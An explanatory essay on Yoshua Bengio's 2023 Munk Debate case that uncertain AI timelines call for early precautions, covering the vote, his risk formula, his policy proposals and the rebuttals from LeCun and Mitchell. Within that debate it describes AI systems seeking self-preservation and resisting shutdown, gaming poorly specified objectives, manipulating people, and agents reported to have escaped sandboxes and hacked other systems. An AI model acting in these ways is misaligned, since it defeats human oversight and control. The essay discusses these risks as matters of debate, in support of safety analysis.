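# Bengio's Munk Debate argument that uncertainty about AI timelines calls for caution

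## The 2023 debate and the disagreement about timing

The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Much of Bengio's case rested on uncertainty about timing. He argued that AI might surpass people within a few years or might take decades, and that because societies are slow to write laws and treaties, the chance that it comes soon is reason enough to start preparing. LeCun and Mitchell disagreed with each other about how far off such AI was.

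The Munk Debates are a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after the speeches, and the side that gains support wins. The AI debate sold out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). Complexity Digest's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the speakers' posts at the time. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind current AI. Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher, was also president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Mitchell was a professor at the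 Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, and had written a popular guide to AI.

Rudyard Griffiths, who chairs the series, moderated the debate. Tegmark, LeCun, Bengio and Mitchell, in that order, each had six minutes for an opening statement. Three-minute rebuttals followed, then about forty minutes of open discussion, and finally closing statements. Griffiths had interviewed all four speakers beforehand, and The Hub (2023), a Canadian outlet, published the interviews.

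In the opening speech, Tegmark described three ways AI smarter than people could end badly. Its goals might not match what people want, or someone might use it to kill. The third danger was that companies, armies and governments that handed their decisions to AI would outcompete those that did not, until people no longer ran anything. Bengio spoke more about the pace of progress. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the hall, summarized Bengio's speech in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* as surprise at the latest models and a conviction that AI was advancing fast enough to need precautions now.

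That surprise was widespread in the spring of 2023. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was about six months old and had reached 100 million monthly users in its first two months (Mannie, 2023). GPT-4, a more capable model, came out in March. Later that month, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), urging all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced that Bengio had signed. A one-sentence statement followed on 30 May, signed by Bengio, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It said that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press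 Release*, 2023). The debate took place a little over three weeks later.

### What the words mean

Griffiths told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately chosen the word "existential", which sets a high bar. In the interviews, Griffiths defined an existential risk as one that either ends human civilisation or knocks it so far off course that it never recovers. On stage, Griffiths used a similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which covers both the early extinction of Earth's intelligent life and the permanent loss of its chance at a good future, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording. A disaster that killed one person in a hundred would therefore probably not qualify. A future in which everyone survives but machines have taken control for good might well qualify, and Bengio made that point in the opening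 statement.

The resolution does not specify how likely such an outcome must be to count as a threat. *Munk Debate on AI*, a viewer's notes from 2025, quotes Tegmark as saying that the pro side was only arguing "that the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun as saying that the risk was "negligible". A risk of one in a million would fit both remarks. The resolution also gives no date, so it would be true today if AI were going to end civilisation in 2150. Mitchell nevertheless argued mostly about the near future, and Bengio and Tegmark responded on the same terms, which is largely why the debate turned so often to timing.

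Two thresholds matter for that question. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), presented to a US Senate subcommittee a month after the debate, defines human-level AI as "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published two days after the debate, describes superhuman AI as outperforming people on a vast array of tasks. The speakers also used "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, and "superintelligence", without always keeping them apart. The difference mattered little to Bengio because he expected machines to pass the human level soon after reaching it, and his forecasts for the two thresholds are almost the same.

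A timeline is an estimate of when AI will cross one of these thresholds, and it is most useful as a range with probabilities attached. Lead time is how long it takes to put safeguards in place, which means doing the safety research, passing laws, and building institutions to enforce them. Bengio's argument compares the two. It also resembles the precautionary principle, which came up during the debate and holds that uncertainty about a grave harm is no reason to delay guarding against it.

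Everyone at the debate had in mind large language models (LLMs), systems such as GPT-4 that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, translate or write code. Bengio and LeCun agreed that the LLMs of 2023 lacked something, which Bengio called System 2, a term from psychology for slow, deliberate reasoning and planning. He told Griffiths that the models had quick, intuitive thinking, and compared them to impulsive machines that blurt out answers, mostly good but sometimes completely wrong.

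### The vote

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the resolution and 33% against. When asked, 92% said the debate might change their minds, which Griffiths thought could be a record for the series. These figures come from the post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023). Von Wendt openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark and had expected them to win easily.

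The closing vote failed because the audience's phone app for voting did not work. Griffiths tried a show of hands, then promised every ticket-holder an emailed ballot within 24 hours and called the result a draw for now. The number of people who filled in the ballot is unknown.

Two versions of the final result have circulated. Von Wendt found 61% for and 39% against at the end of the video, but a commenter under the same post later copied an updated tally of 64% to 36% from the debate's own page. The updated tally is the better figure because it fits the organisers' results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), which gives a swing of 3% and a win for the con team. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives the con side a gain of 4%. Rounding may explain the difference, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% would appear as 67 to 64 but is nearly four points. Either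 way, LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules of the series, though almost two thirds of the recorded vote was still against them.

A three-point drop is weak evidence. If the people who answered the email were a random sample of a large audience, the margin of error on a result of 64% would be about five points either way with 300 replies. With 1,000 replies it would be about three points, so even then the drop would be barely distinguishable from chance.

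The people who replied were probably not a random sample, which is the worse problem. People who return a ballot a day later may differ from those who don't, and a small difference in response rates could account for the whole swing. For example, if nobody in the hall changed their mind, but half of the original yes voters and 57% of the no voters replied, the emailed vote would be 64 to 36, as reported.

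The figure also cannot show how many people changed their minds. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience did, but a swing is a net number, so people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. The little other evidence doesn't help much. Von Wendt counted the raised hands of the people seated behind the stage and got nearly a tie, which would suggest a larger move towards LeCun and Mitchell, though that group may not have been typical. Gans was on the con side before the debate and stayed there, having found all four cases too superficial to convince. One commenter under von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but still shifted towards Bengio, because the con side had offered nothing new to someone who already agreed with it.

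### When the speakers expected it

Tegmark thought superhuman AI could be imminent, and told Griffiths that many people expected it in two years, "or maybe even next year". Bengio did not know when it would come and thought it could take anywhere from a few years to a few decades. In the FAQ, he gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years, much shorter than his estimate before ChatGPT. LeCun thought engineers would reach human-level AI gradually, but not by making LLMs bigger. Mitchell did not expect AI of that kind in the foreseeable future.

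Mitchell fits a summary of the debate as two people who thought the machines were close against two who thought them far away. She told Griffiths that she did not expect AI "in any near future" to become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life, but she did not claim that it never could. She thought nobody could say what AI might be like in 500 years, and on stage she accepted that human-level machine intelligence is possible in principle. She gave no number of years, so it is hard to say how far ahead she meant.

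LeCun, by contrast, assumed in the interview that people would one day build systems with superhuman intelligence, and he described how they would do it. He also brought up Hinton, who had recently cut his own estimate from 50 or 100 years to perhaps 20. LeCun disputed Hinton's worry that an intelligent system would want to dominate, but not the new estimate. He took much the same position in the debate. Von Wendt's table of the four positions has LeCun answering yes to whether such AI is possible in the foreseeable future, though with important elements still missing, and *Munk Debate on AI* separates his view from Mitchell's on this point.

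Bengio gave the most specific evidence when he told the Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun all now believed the plausible timeframe for human-level AI to be "within a few years to a couple of decades". He had made a similar remark to Griffiths before the debate. This is an opponent's report of LeCun's view and deserves some caution, since LeCun put no date on human-level AI in his own interview. At a symposium in Hong Kong he said that it could take "decades", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Will Take "Decades" to Reach Human-Level Intelligence, Says Godfather of AI*. Griffiths understood LeCun to have ruled out AGI on any reasonable timescale. When he put this to Tegmark, Tegmark replied that LeCun had shortened his timelines a bit but should speak for himself. "Decades" and "a couple of decades" can both be true. Probably LeCun's range overlapped with Bengio's and he gave less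 weight to the early years.

Second-hand figures from this debate need checking. Von Wendt's table originally listed Bengio's probability of existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected this in the comments, explaining that the numbers were estimates of the chance of superhuman AI. He said he had collected them by a show of hands at a workshop of researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward.

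LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about the date, so Bengio had to answer two different objections. He and Mitchell disagreed about whether an early arrival was likely enough to be worth planning for. LeCun could accept that it was and still see no cause for alarm, because he expected engineers to build such systems gradually and make them safe along the way. Moving the forecast ten years in either direction would not have settled LeCun's disagreement with Bengio.

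## Bengio's argument for preparing before the date is known

Bengio made parts of his argument in the interview with Griffiths, on stage, and in three texts over the next two months: the FAQ, the Senate testimony, and an August blog post about why AI researchers disagree, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). Together, these parts form an argument with six steps.

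1. The brain is a biological machine, and there is no evidence that people cannot build machines at least as intelligent. Machines that reached the human level would soon pass it, because computers can share what they learn far faster than people can. Bengio puts human speech at 39 bits a second, whereas connected computers can exchange trillions of the numbers that make up a trained model.
2. Recent progress surprised the experts, Bengio included. It came mostly from more computing power and more data, with little new science. People who failed to foresee that jump have little reason to be confident about the next one.
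3. The AI of 2023 still lacked System 2 abilities. Many researchers were working on them, and might succeed within a few years or need decades.
4. Society adapts slowly. Bengio's comparison was climate change, on which governments have had decades to act and have done "not much".
5. The harm could be immense and irreversible, so nobody can count on learning from the first disaster.
6. Work on safeguards should therefore start now, "whether it's three years or 30 years" until such AI arrives, as he told Griffiths in the interview that The Hub published.

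LeCun shared Bengio's view that something was missing, but according to Bengio's Senate testimony, Hinton thought researchers probably already had all the necessary ingredients.

The argument depends heavily on its third step. If System 2 abilities were certain to take 50 years, governments could postpone most of the work. Bengio had both public and private evidence that they might take only a few years. The public evidence was that GPT-4 reasoned visibly better than ChatGPT had at its release, apparently with no change in the basic design, and that companies were investing billions of dollars in further advances. The private evidence came from his own research. For more than two years he had been working on a way to train large neural networks that might close the gap, and this work persuaded him that a breakthrough could be near. His judgment deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check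 it, and researchers often expect too much of their own methods.

### How his estimate moved

Bengio had not always worried about losing control of AI. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a forum post about an interview he gave in 2016, quotes him as more concerned about misuse, such as military applications and manipulative advertising, than about "computers taking over the world". In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of advanced AI. He understood the argument but thought the problem was far in the future.

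When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by what it got right. He had not expected a machine to master language so soon, and GPT-4 then showed progress on reasoning as well. He shortened his estimate of AI timelines and described the change three times in the summer of 2023, in slightly different terms.

| Text (2023) | What he was estimating | Earlier estimate | New estimate | Stated confidence |
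|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ, June | Superhuman AI | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years | 95% |
| Senate testimony, July | Human-level AI | A few decades to a century | A few years to a couple of decades | None given |
| Blog post, August | Human-level AI | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years | 90% |

Counted from June 2023, the new range runs from mid-2028 to mid-2043. Moving from 95% to 90% confidence doubles the chance that the range is wrong, from one in 20 to one in 10. If he thought arrival before the range was as likely as arrival after it, his probability for the first five years rose from 2.5% to 5%. He gave no reason for the change. The two figures refer to different thresholds, and he may have been giving round numbers for a rough judgment.

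The range is also hard to reconcile with some of his other remarks. Three years and 30 years both lie outside it. He told the senators that there was "a significant probability that superhuman AI is just a few years away", which doesn't fit well with a 2.5% chance of its arriving within five years, unless "a few" means six or seven. He also told Griffiths that he didn't really know when it would happen, yet a 15-year window held with 95% confidence is a fairly precise forecast.

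None of this weakens the argument much, because it would work as well with a wider range. In the FAQ, Bengio accepted that others might reject his distribution of dates, but he did not see how they could rule out an arrival within a few years. He later gave similar figures. Improve the News' *Claims from Yoshua Bengio* reports that he said in December 2023 that his timeline for losing control of AI was "five years at least, maybe 20", although losing control is a different event from building the system.

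The workshop poll that gave 10% to 50% for superhuman AI is separate evidence. When he corrected von Wendt's table, Bengio added that most of those polled had little or no exposure to AI safety. That makes the result more interesting, because they had not come to the workshop already worried. But they voted by raising their hands, so they could see how their colleagues were voting. Bengio did not report how many took part, and his correction gives no deadline. The FAQ mentions a poll of researchers, probably the same one, to support the view that someone could find the missing pieces within ten years.

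### Lead time

The six steps contain two independent reasons for acting early. The first is lead time. Bengio told the senators that an arrival within five years would be particularly worrying because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need significantly longer than that to deal with the threats.

Suppose that preparation takes 20 years and that superhuman AI will arrive in either three years or 30. Governments that start now will be ready in year 20, which is ten years before the later date but 17 years after the earlier one. If they wait 11 years, they will be ready in year 31 and miss both dates. Waiting 11 years is therefore a mistake whichever date is right.

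The example does not by itself show that work must begin today, because a delay of nine years would still leave enough time before the later date. Even work that starts now would not be finished by the earlier date, though three years of research and lawmaking might protect people better than none. Bengio said in the interview that people can always do something to make a bad outcome less likely.

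The case for starting at once is stronger when AI could arrive at any point in a range of years. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time between five and 20 years from now, and that preparation takes ten years. Governments that start today have a two-in-three chance of being ready before AI arrives. If they start five years from now, the chance falls to one in three. Each year of delay lowers the chance by about seven percentage points, until it reaches zero after ten years. This holds even if nobody knows the date, but governments need some idea of the range and of how long preparation takes.

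Bengio gave no figure for how long preparation takes. As evidence, he cited the general slowness of governments, with climate change as the main example. Climate change may not be typical, since cutting emissions means replacing much of the world's energy supply. A single national law can be quicker. At the time of the debate, Canada was working on an artificial intelligence and data act, which the government expected to take effect no sooner than 2025, according to Global News. An international treaty would probably take longer, and technical research on controlling AI has no timetable.

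### The size of the harm

The other reason is that a catastrophe would be so bad that even a small chance of it deserves attention. This reason holds however long preparation takes. In the FAQ, Bengio proposed that people estimate this chance by breaking it into the probabilities of four statements, which he found easier to think about than the whole. All four assume that society and its regulations do not change in any relevant way.

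- PA is the probability that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- PB is the probability that, if so, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- PC is the probability that, if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself. This person need not mean any harm.
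- PD is the probability that existing defences will protect people even if one of those things happens.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle term is the chance that at least one person gives the AI a dangerous instruction, through malice or by mistake. It equals 1 minus the product of the chance that nobody does so deliberately and the chance that nobody does so accidentally. The last term is the chance that the defences fail.

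The following values are illustrative and not Bengio's. If PA is 0.2, PB is 0.5, PC is 0.4 and PD is 0.7, the middle term is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the defences fail with probability 1 − PD = 0.3. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.042, or 4.2%.

A sceptic who thinks superhuman AI is ten times less likely to arrive within the decade would enter 0.02 for PA, and the calculated risk would fall to 0.42%. Doubt about timing reduces the risk in proportion but does not remove it. The formula also makes a later arrival look safer than it is, because it counts only the next ten years. Someone who was sure that superhuman AI would arrive in year 15 would enter zero for PA and get a risk of zero, even though the danger would come only five years after the period the formula covers.

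The formula also shows why the mistake about the workshop poll mattered. If PA is between 10% and 50% and the other values stay as above, the risk of catastrophe is between about 2% and 10.5%. Treating the poll result as the probability of catastrophe would therefore have overstated the risk almost fivefold.

Bengio knew that nobody could supply the four numbers with confidence, so he suggested collecting many people's estimates and averaging the final products. This can give a different answer from averaging each number first. For example, two experts might agree that the middle term is 0.7. One puts PA at 0.4 and PD at 0.5, and gets a risk of 14%. The other puts PA at zero and PD at 0.9, and gets a risk of zero. Their answers average 7%, but their average PA of 0.2 and average PD of 0.7 would give 4.2%. The second figure is lower because averaging each number first hides the fact that the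 expert who expects AI sooner also trusts the defences less.

One weakness of the formula is that its middle term treats deliberate and accidental misuse as independent. They probably aren't, since easy access to powerful systems would make both more likely. With the values above, the true middle term could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, so the risk could be from 3% to 5.4%. The error from assuming independence is small compared with the uncertainty in the four inputs.

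In July 2023, Bengio estimated the chance that AI turns on humanity, either by itself or in human hands, at about 20%. ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) described how AI experts had begun asking each other for this estimate, which they called their "p(doom)". *P(Doom)*, a prediction-market page that quotes Bengio's interview, lists the figures behind his estimate. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, a chance above 50% that AI or its users would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale, and a "maybe 50 per cent" chance of holding off the attack. Multiplying these gives 20% only if the second figure is 80%. If it is exactly 50%, the result is 12.5%.

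This 20% covers all outcomes Bengio called "catastrophic", including severe damage to democracy and human rights. People could recover from some of those outcomes, so the 20% is not the probability of an existential catastrophe as the debate defined it. He did not estimate how much of the 20% would meet that stricter definition.

Bengio has continued to base his argument on the size of the possible harm. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he said that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. The 4.2% in the example is well above 1% and the sceptic's 0.42% is below it, but Bengio did not say that he would accept a smaller risk. His reasoning can be compared to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough stake outweighs almost any doubt.

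### Caution in claims and caution in decisions

Bengio called his general attitude "agnostic prudence" in the FAQ, replying to the point that researchers often overcome one obstacle and then find another. He agreed that there might be a major unseen obstacle to superhuman AI, and also that there might not be. He does not claim to know, but he would prepare anyway because the possible harm is so great and because he and his colleagues had just failed to predict how fast AI would improve.

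He also distinguished "unlikely" events, which people have good reason to think will not happen, from "uncertain" ones, which may be quite plausible even though nobody knows the details. Bengio thought the right response to an uncertain event was to study it until the details became clearer. He gave a similar answer to a Canadian House of Commons committee, according to openparliament.ca. "Nobody has a crystal ball", he said, so public policy should fund the work that would let people see further ahead, and should steer away from the catastrophic cases in the meantime.

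In the August post he illustrated the difference between scientific and practical caution with a story about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. In 1939 they were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction, which could lead to an atomic bomb, was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10%. As Szilard later told it, Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take every precaution.

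Fermi and Szilard may have agreed about the odds. Fermi was careful about what he claimed, as a scientist should be when the evidence is thin, while Szilard was careful about what to do. Bengio, who credits the general point to the political scientist Allan Dafoe, wanted AI researchers to do both, avoiding claims they can't support and taking precautions when they must decide under uncertainty. A researcher can decline to say that superhuman AI is coming within ten years, because the evidence doesn't support that claim, and still favour precautions in case it does come. In the Senate testimony, Bengio borrowed a comparison from the journalist Kelsey Piper: if experts disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, nobody would let it take off.

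The story illustrates the distinction well but is poor evidence about AI. People remember it because the chain reaction turned out to be possible. Many other 10% possibilities have not come true, and people rarely tell stories about the precautions they prompted. Szilard's rule also doesn't specify how much to spend on a 10% chance, since "all the necessary precautions" could mean almost anything.

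### What he asked governments to do

Bengio's Senate testimony of 25 July 2023 is his most detailed account of what preparation should involve. He asked for three large efforts, with investment on the scale of the space programme or nuclear technology.

The largest preparation Bengio proposed was national and international regulation. He wanted mandatory safety standards that governments could update quickly, independent audits, and criminal penalties for developing or releasing systems with dangerous capabilities. He thought the scrutiny should go beyond what the pharmaceutical, transport and nuclear industries face. Eventually, he wanted a worldwide treaty, with a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

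He also asked for much more research on AI safety and governance, with the results open to everyone. Research on defences against rogue AI, or against people using AI to do harm, would need more secrecy. For this research he proposed a network of highly secure laboratories in several countries, ideally run by non-profits independent of governments and under multilateral oversight. He preferred a network to a single centre because the laboratories could pursue different ideas and the network would be more robust.

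Among the more specific measures were:

- licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, and limits on who can obtain the code and trained models;
- registration of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power;
- documented safety analysis before training, before release and afterwards;
- strict rules or bans on kinds of AI known to develop goals of their own, until there is clear evidence that they are safe;
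- limits on what capable systems can do in the world, for instance over the internet;
- labels on AI-generated content, and social media accounts tied to people who have registered in person.

Many of these correspond to parts of the formula. Limits on access would reduce PB and PC, and research on defences would raise PD. Bengio noted in the FAQ that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall risk by almost as much. A rough calculation supports this. If everyone with access is equally likely to give a dangerous instruction, independently of everyone else, a thousandfold cut in their number reduces the middle term from 0.7 to about 0.0012, and the risk in the example from 4.2% to about 0.007%. This is a much larger reduction than the sceptic gets from doubting the date. The calculation assumes that the restriction works and that those who keep access are no more dangerous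 than those who lose it.

The measures also differ in how long they take. A company could begin documenting its safety analysis within months, and a legislature could require registration without knowing what superhuman AI will look like. A treaty would need the agreement of rival governments. Research might take decades or fail, and passing a law can't shorten it. If Bengio's shorter dates are right, only the quick measures would be in place in time.

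According to Global News, Bengio said at the end of the debate that he expected to shift his research towards safety, or towards applications that pose little danger, such as health care and the environment.

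## The replies of LeCun and Mitchell

LeCun and Mitchell both rejected Bengio's case, but on different grounds. During the discussion, one speaker compared the situation to being in a boat that might be heading for a waterfall. In this analogy, Bengio worried about the waterfall, Mitchell doubted that it existed, and a third view was that people would find a solution when they got closer. The third view is close to LeCun's. Video Highlight's automatic summary doesn't identify the speaker, but it was probably Tegmark or LeCun, since the speaker mentioned Bengio and Mitchell by name.

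### LeCun: safety as engineering

LeCun told Griffiths that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem". Engineers make a jet engine safe by finding out how it fails, and they can't do that without an engine. In 2023 nobody had invented the architecture of human-level AI, so LeCun said in the interview with The Hub that demanding it be safe was "like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930". If he is right, Bengio's argument about lead time is much weaker, because there is little point in trying to start safety work before the architecture exists.

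Bengio wrote in the FAQ that he "used to think exactly like this", replying to a version of the argument about writing airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. By 2023 he thought AI was well past that stage. It was already in wide use, and existing models were a good guide to their successors, which he expected to be large neural networks trained further to reason and plan. He also argued that governments can license, monitor and audit a dangerous technology, and test what it can do, without knowing exactly what form it will take. People proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, long before the bomb, and the international rules on biological agents apply regardless of the pathogen.

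This answer works well for laws and institutions but less well for technical research, because a safety method developed for one kind of AI may be useless for the next. Bengio conceded that it is hard to write rules for something that doesn't exist yet.

The jet comparison also supports Bengio's case more than LeCun intended. LeCun acknowledged that making jets safe had taken decades of hard engineering, which is the kind of lead time that worried Bengio. Engineers also learned from crashes that each killed hundreds of people at most. Tegmark had already objected in the opening speech that gradual refinement might work for weaker technologies but not for superhuman AI.

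LeCun still uses the comparison. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026). He was arguing against calls to slow AI down, but Bengio would accept the condition, since he had asked the US Senate for mandatory safety standards, among other things.

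LeCun also rejected the idea that a superintelligent machine might suddenly appear. He said people would have to build it deliberately, in stages. They might start with a system about as smart as a mouse and check that it behaved properly before making it smarter. Early versions would run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where engineers could switch them off. Gans had another reason to expect slow progress. A machine trying to upgrade itself would face the same problem people do, because its smarter successor might compete with it. The machine would have to stop, or take time to solve the control problem first.

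Bengio agreed that slow progress would give society a chance to adapt. He worried most that capabilities might jump suddenly if someone discovered a better algorithm and ran it on the vast data and computing power that companies already have. The resulting system could be far more capable than anything yet tested, so tests on earlier machines would be a poor guide to its behavior. LeCun gave this worry some support in his interview when he granted that very large models had properties that were "somewhat unexpected but not entirely surprising". Bengio also had doubts about sealing systems off, because operators still have to communicate with the system and it might influence them, and because companies make money by releasing their systems widely.

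OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped test environments, or sandboxes, and hacked other systems, according to Reuters. In an interview published in October 2026, LeCun attributed the rogue agents to leaky sandboxes (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). This fits his view that the fault lies in the engineering and that the machines have no urge to rebel. But building in stages is safe only if the sandbox holds at each stage, and these sandboxes failed. In LeCun's favour, the leaks came to light before any agent could cause a catastrophe, so engineers have a chance to fix them. Bengio worries that a more capable agent might cause a catastrophe before they can.

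LeCun said that if engineers could not make such a machine safe, "we're just not going to build it". He argued that nobody would want a dangerous machine, so only people with bad intentions would have a reason to make one. His examples were nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets, which had both looked promising in the 1950s before people abandoned them as too dangerous.

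Bengio replied in the FAQ that people can be greedy, malicious or wrong. They may not realise that something is unsafe, or may knowingly take an excessive risk. He cited the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere. He also borrowed Stuart Russell's example of fossil fuel companies deceiving the public for decades in pursuit of profit.

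The fossil fuel example is probably the better guide to AI. A nuclear-powered car endangers its buyer, who has good reason to refuse it, whereas most of the damage from fossil fuels falls on other people, later, and companies have kept selling them. Project Orion is also an awkward example for LeCun, because the 1963 treaty against nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space did much to end it. Even Gans, who took the con side, wrote that LeCun had made him "very nervous" about trusting scientists to sort out the problems, though his concerns were shorter-term and unrelated to superintelligence.

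LeCun accepted that some people would try to misuse AI, but said "there's many more good guys who can use the same, more powerful AI" (quoted in infonews.ca's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI*). Social networks, for instance, already used AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. Bengio agreed that AI could help with defence, but said defenders would first need a powerful AI they could trust.

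### LeCun's design for safe AI

LeCun considered LLMs, which generate their answers piece by piece, "intrinsically unsafe", but he thought he knew how to build an AI that people could trust. His proposal, objective-driven AI, would use a model of the world to predict the results of its actions, then choose a plan that met its objectives without breaking built-in safety constraints. Engineers could also build in something like empathy.

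LeCun also argued that AI would not want to take over. People seek dominance, he said, because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, like baboons and chimpanzees. Orangutans have no such desire, and even among people, the smartest are not generally the ones who want to lead. He concluded that engineers could build machines that were both intelligent and subservient.

Bengio's worry doesn't depend on a machine wanting dominance, because a system will usually do better at whatever goal it has if it keeps running and has some control over its surroundings. A system told to keep a power grid working, for example, can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. LeCun's orangutan example shows that an intelligent creature need not want dominance for its own sake, but not that a machine would never seek control as a means to something else.

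LeCun could add a constraint that the system must always let people switch it off. Bengio doubted that anyone could specify objectives and constraints precisely enough. A measure that seems to capture what people want often stops doing so once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A student graded only on test scores may learn to pass tests and little else. Bengio expected small errors of this kind to matter more as systems became more powerful. Even a perfect set of objectives would protect people only until someone replaced it, and AI researchers routinely change their systems' goals.

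On stage, Bengio remarked that by proposing a solution, LeCun had accepted that there was a problem. LeCun could fairly reply that a problem engineers are going to solve is not an existential threat, but he could not promise that they would solve this one. He told Griffiths that nobody had built his solution, "[s]o we don't know if it works", and a moment later said he was not worried because he had a solution.

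Bengio and LeCun had the same argument online in October 2023. Bengio repeated that nobody yet understood how to design powerful AI safely, and LeCun urged people to design for safety instead of imagining catastrophes, according to VentureBeat. LeCun later told an audience in Paris that AI should be "controllable and safe by design". He said safety in LLMs comes from fine-tuning, extra training added at the end (Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* has a transcript). In Seoul he spoke more favorably of LLMs, saying fine-tuning could stop them from giving dangerous answers. By then he had left Meta and founded AMI Labs, and he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

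Bengio has moved closer to LeCun on whether safe design is possible. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 his work at LawZero, a research organisation he helped create, had made him very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. He recalled that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had "no notion" of how to fix the problem.

LeCun and Bengio still favour different designs. LeCun would give the machine objectives and constrain how it pursues them. In the FAQ, Bengio preferred a system with no goals, which would only answer questions, as truthfully as the evidence allowed. He thinks even a good design needs regulation, because someone could turn a safe question-answering system into an agent. Auto-GPT had already done this with ChatGPT by using its answers to decide what to do next.

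### Mitchell: no evidence of an existential threat

Mitchell argued that no scientific evidence supported the resolution. She called the scenarios of existential threat unfounded speculation, and compared restricting AI because of them to halting vaccines because of unfounded fears.

Mitchell told Griffiths about a case in which the facts were less alarming than the headlines. *The New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into it and found that a person had guided GPT-4 with prompts, suggested hiring someone through TaskRabbit, and typed everything in. GPT-4 couldn't access the web. She saw the AI of 2023 as a set of tools with no desires or agency.

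Bengio answered that the trend in AI's abilities is itself evidence. The rebuttals included a comparison with a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, which recalls Bertrand Russell's example of a claim that nobody can disprove. One speaker replied that there is no evidence of the teapot but clear evidence that AI systems have been getting more intelligent. The speaker was probably Bengio, because the reply came in the same rebuttal as his remark about LeCun's solution.

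This answer is incomplete, because Mitchell could accept the whole trend and still ask why a more capable system would do terrible harm. To explain that, Bengio relied on the argument about self-preservation and on evidence that AI systems can already pursue goals their designers never intended. None of this is direct evidence of an existential threat, but waiting for such evidence would mean waiting too long, since nobody can observe an extinction in advance.

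Mitchell's point about agency has held up less well than her account of the CAPTCHA story. The agents that escaped their sandboxes in 2026 may also have had no desires, but they still hacked other systems.

Mitchell also pointed out that similar predictions about superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s had been wrong. Those failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year, but they are weaker evidence that such machines are far away, since the early forecasts would have failed whether the true date was 2030 or 2130. Researchers have also underestimated the pace of progress. Tegmark told Griffiths that only three years earlier, most of them had thought machines were decades away from mastering language.

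### Common sense and power

Mitchell's most interesting argument was about the familiar scenario in which a superintelligent machine is told to fix climate change and does so by wiping out humanity. She called it a fallacy to imagine a machine "smarter than humans in all respects" that lacked common sense about people. She said a machine that intelligent would understand what people meant, and if it didn't, nobody would give it "unchecked autonomy and resources".

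Bengio disputed both parts of this. He said a machine might fully understand what people want and still not do it, and compared it to companies that look for loopholes in the law, often knowing what the law is for. He also thought an AI could be dangerous without surpassing people at everything. One that was very good with language might manipulate people or pay them to act for it.

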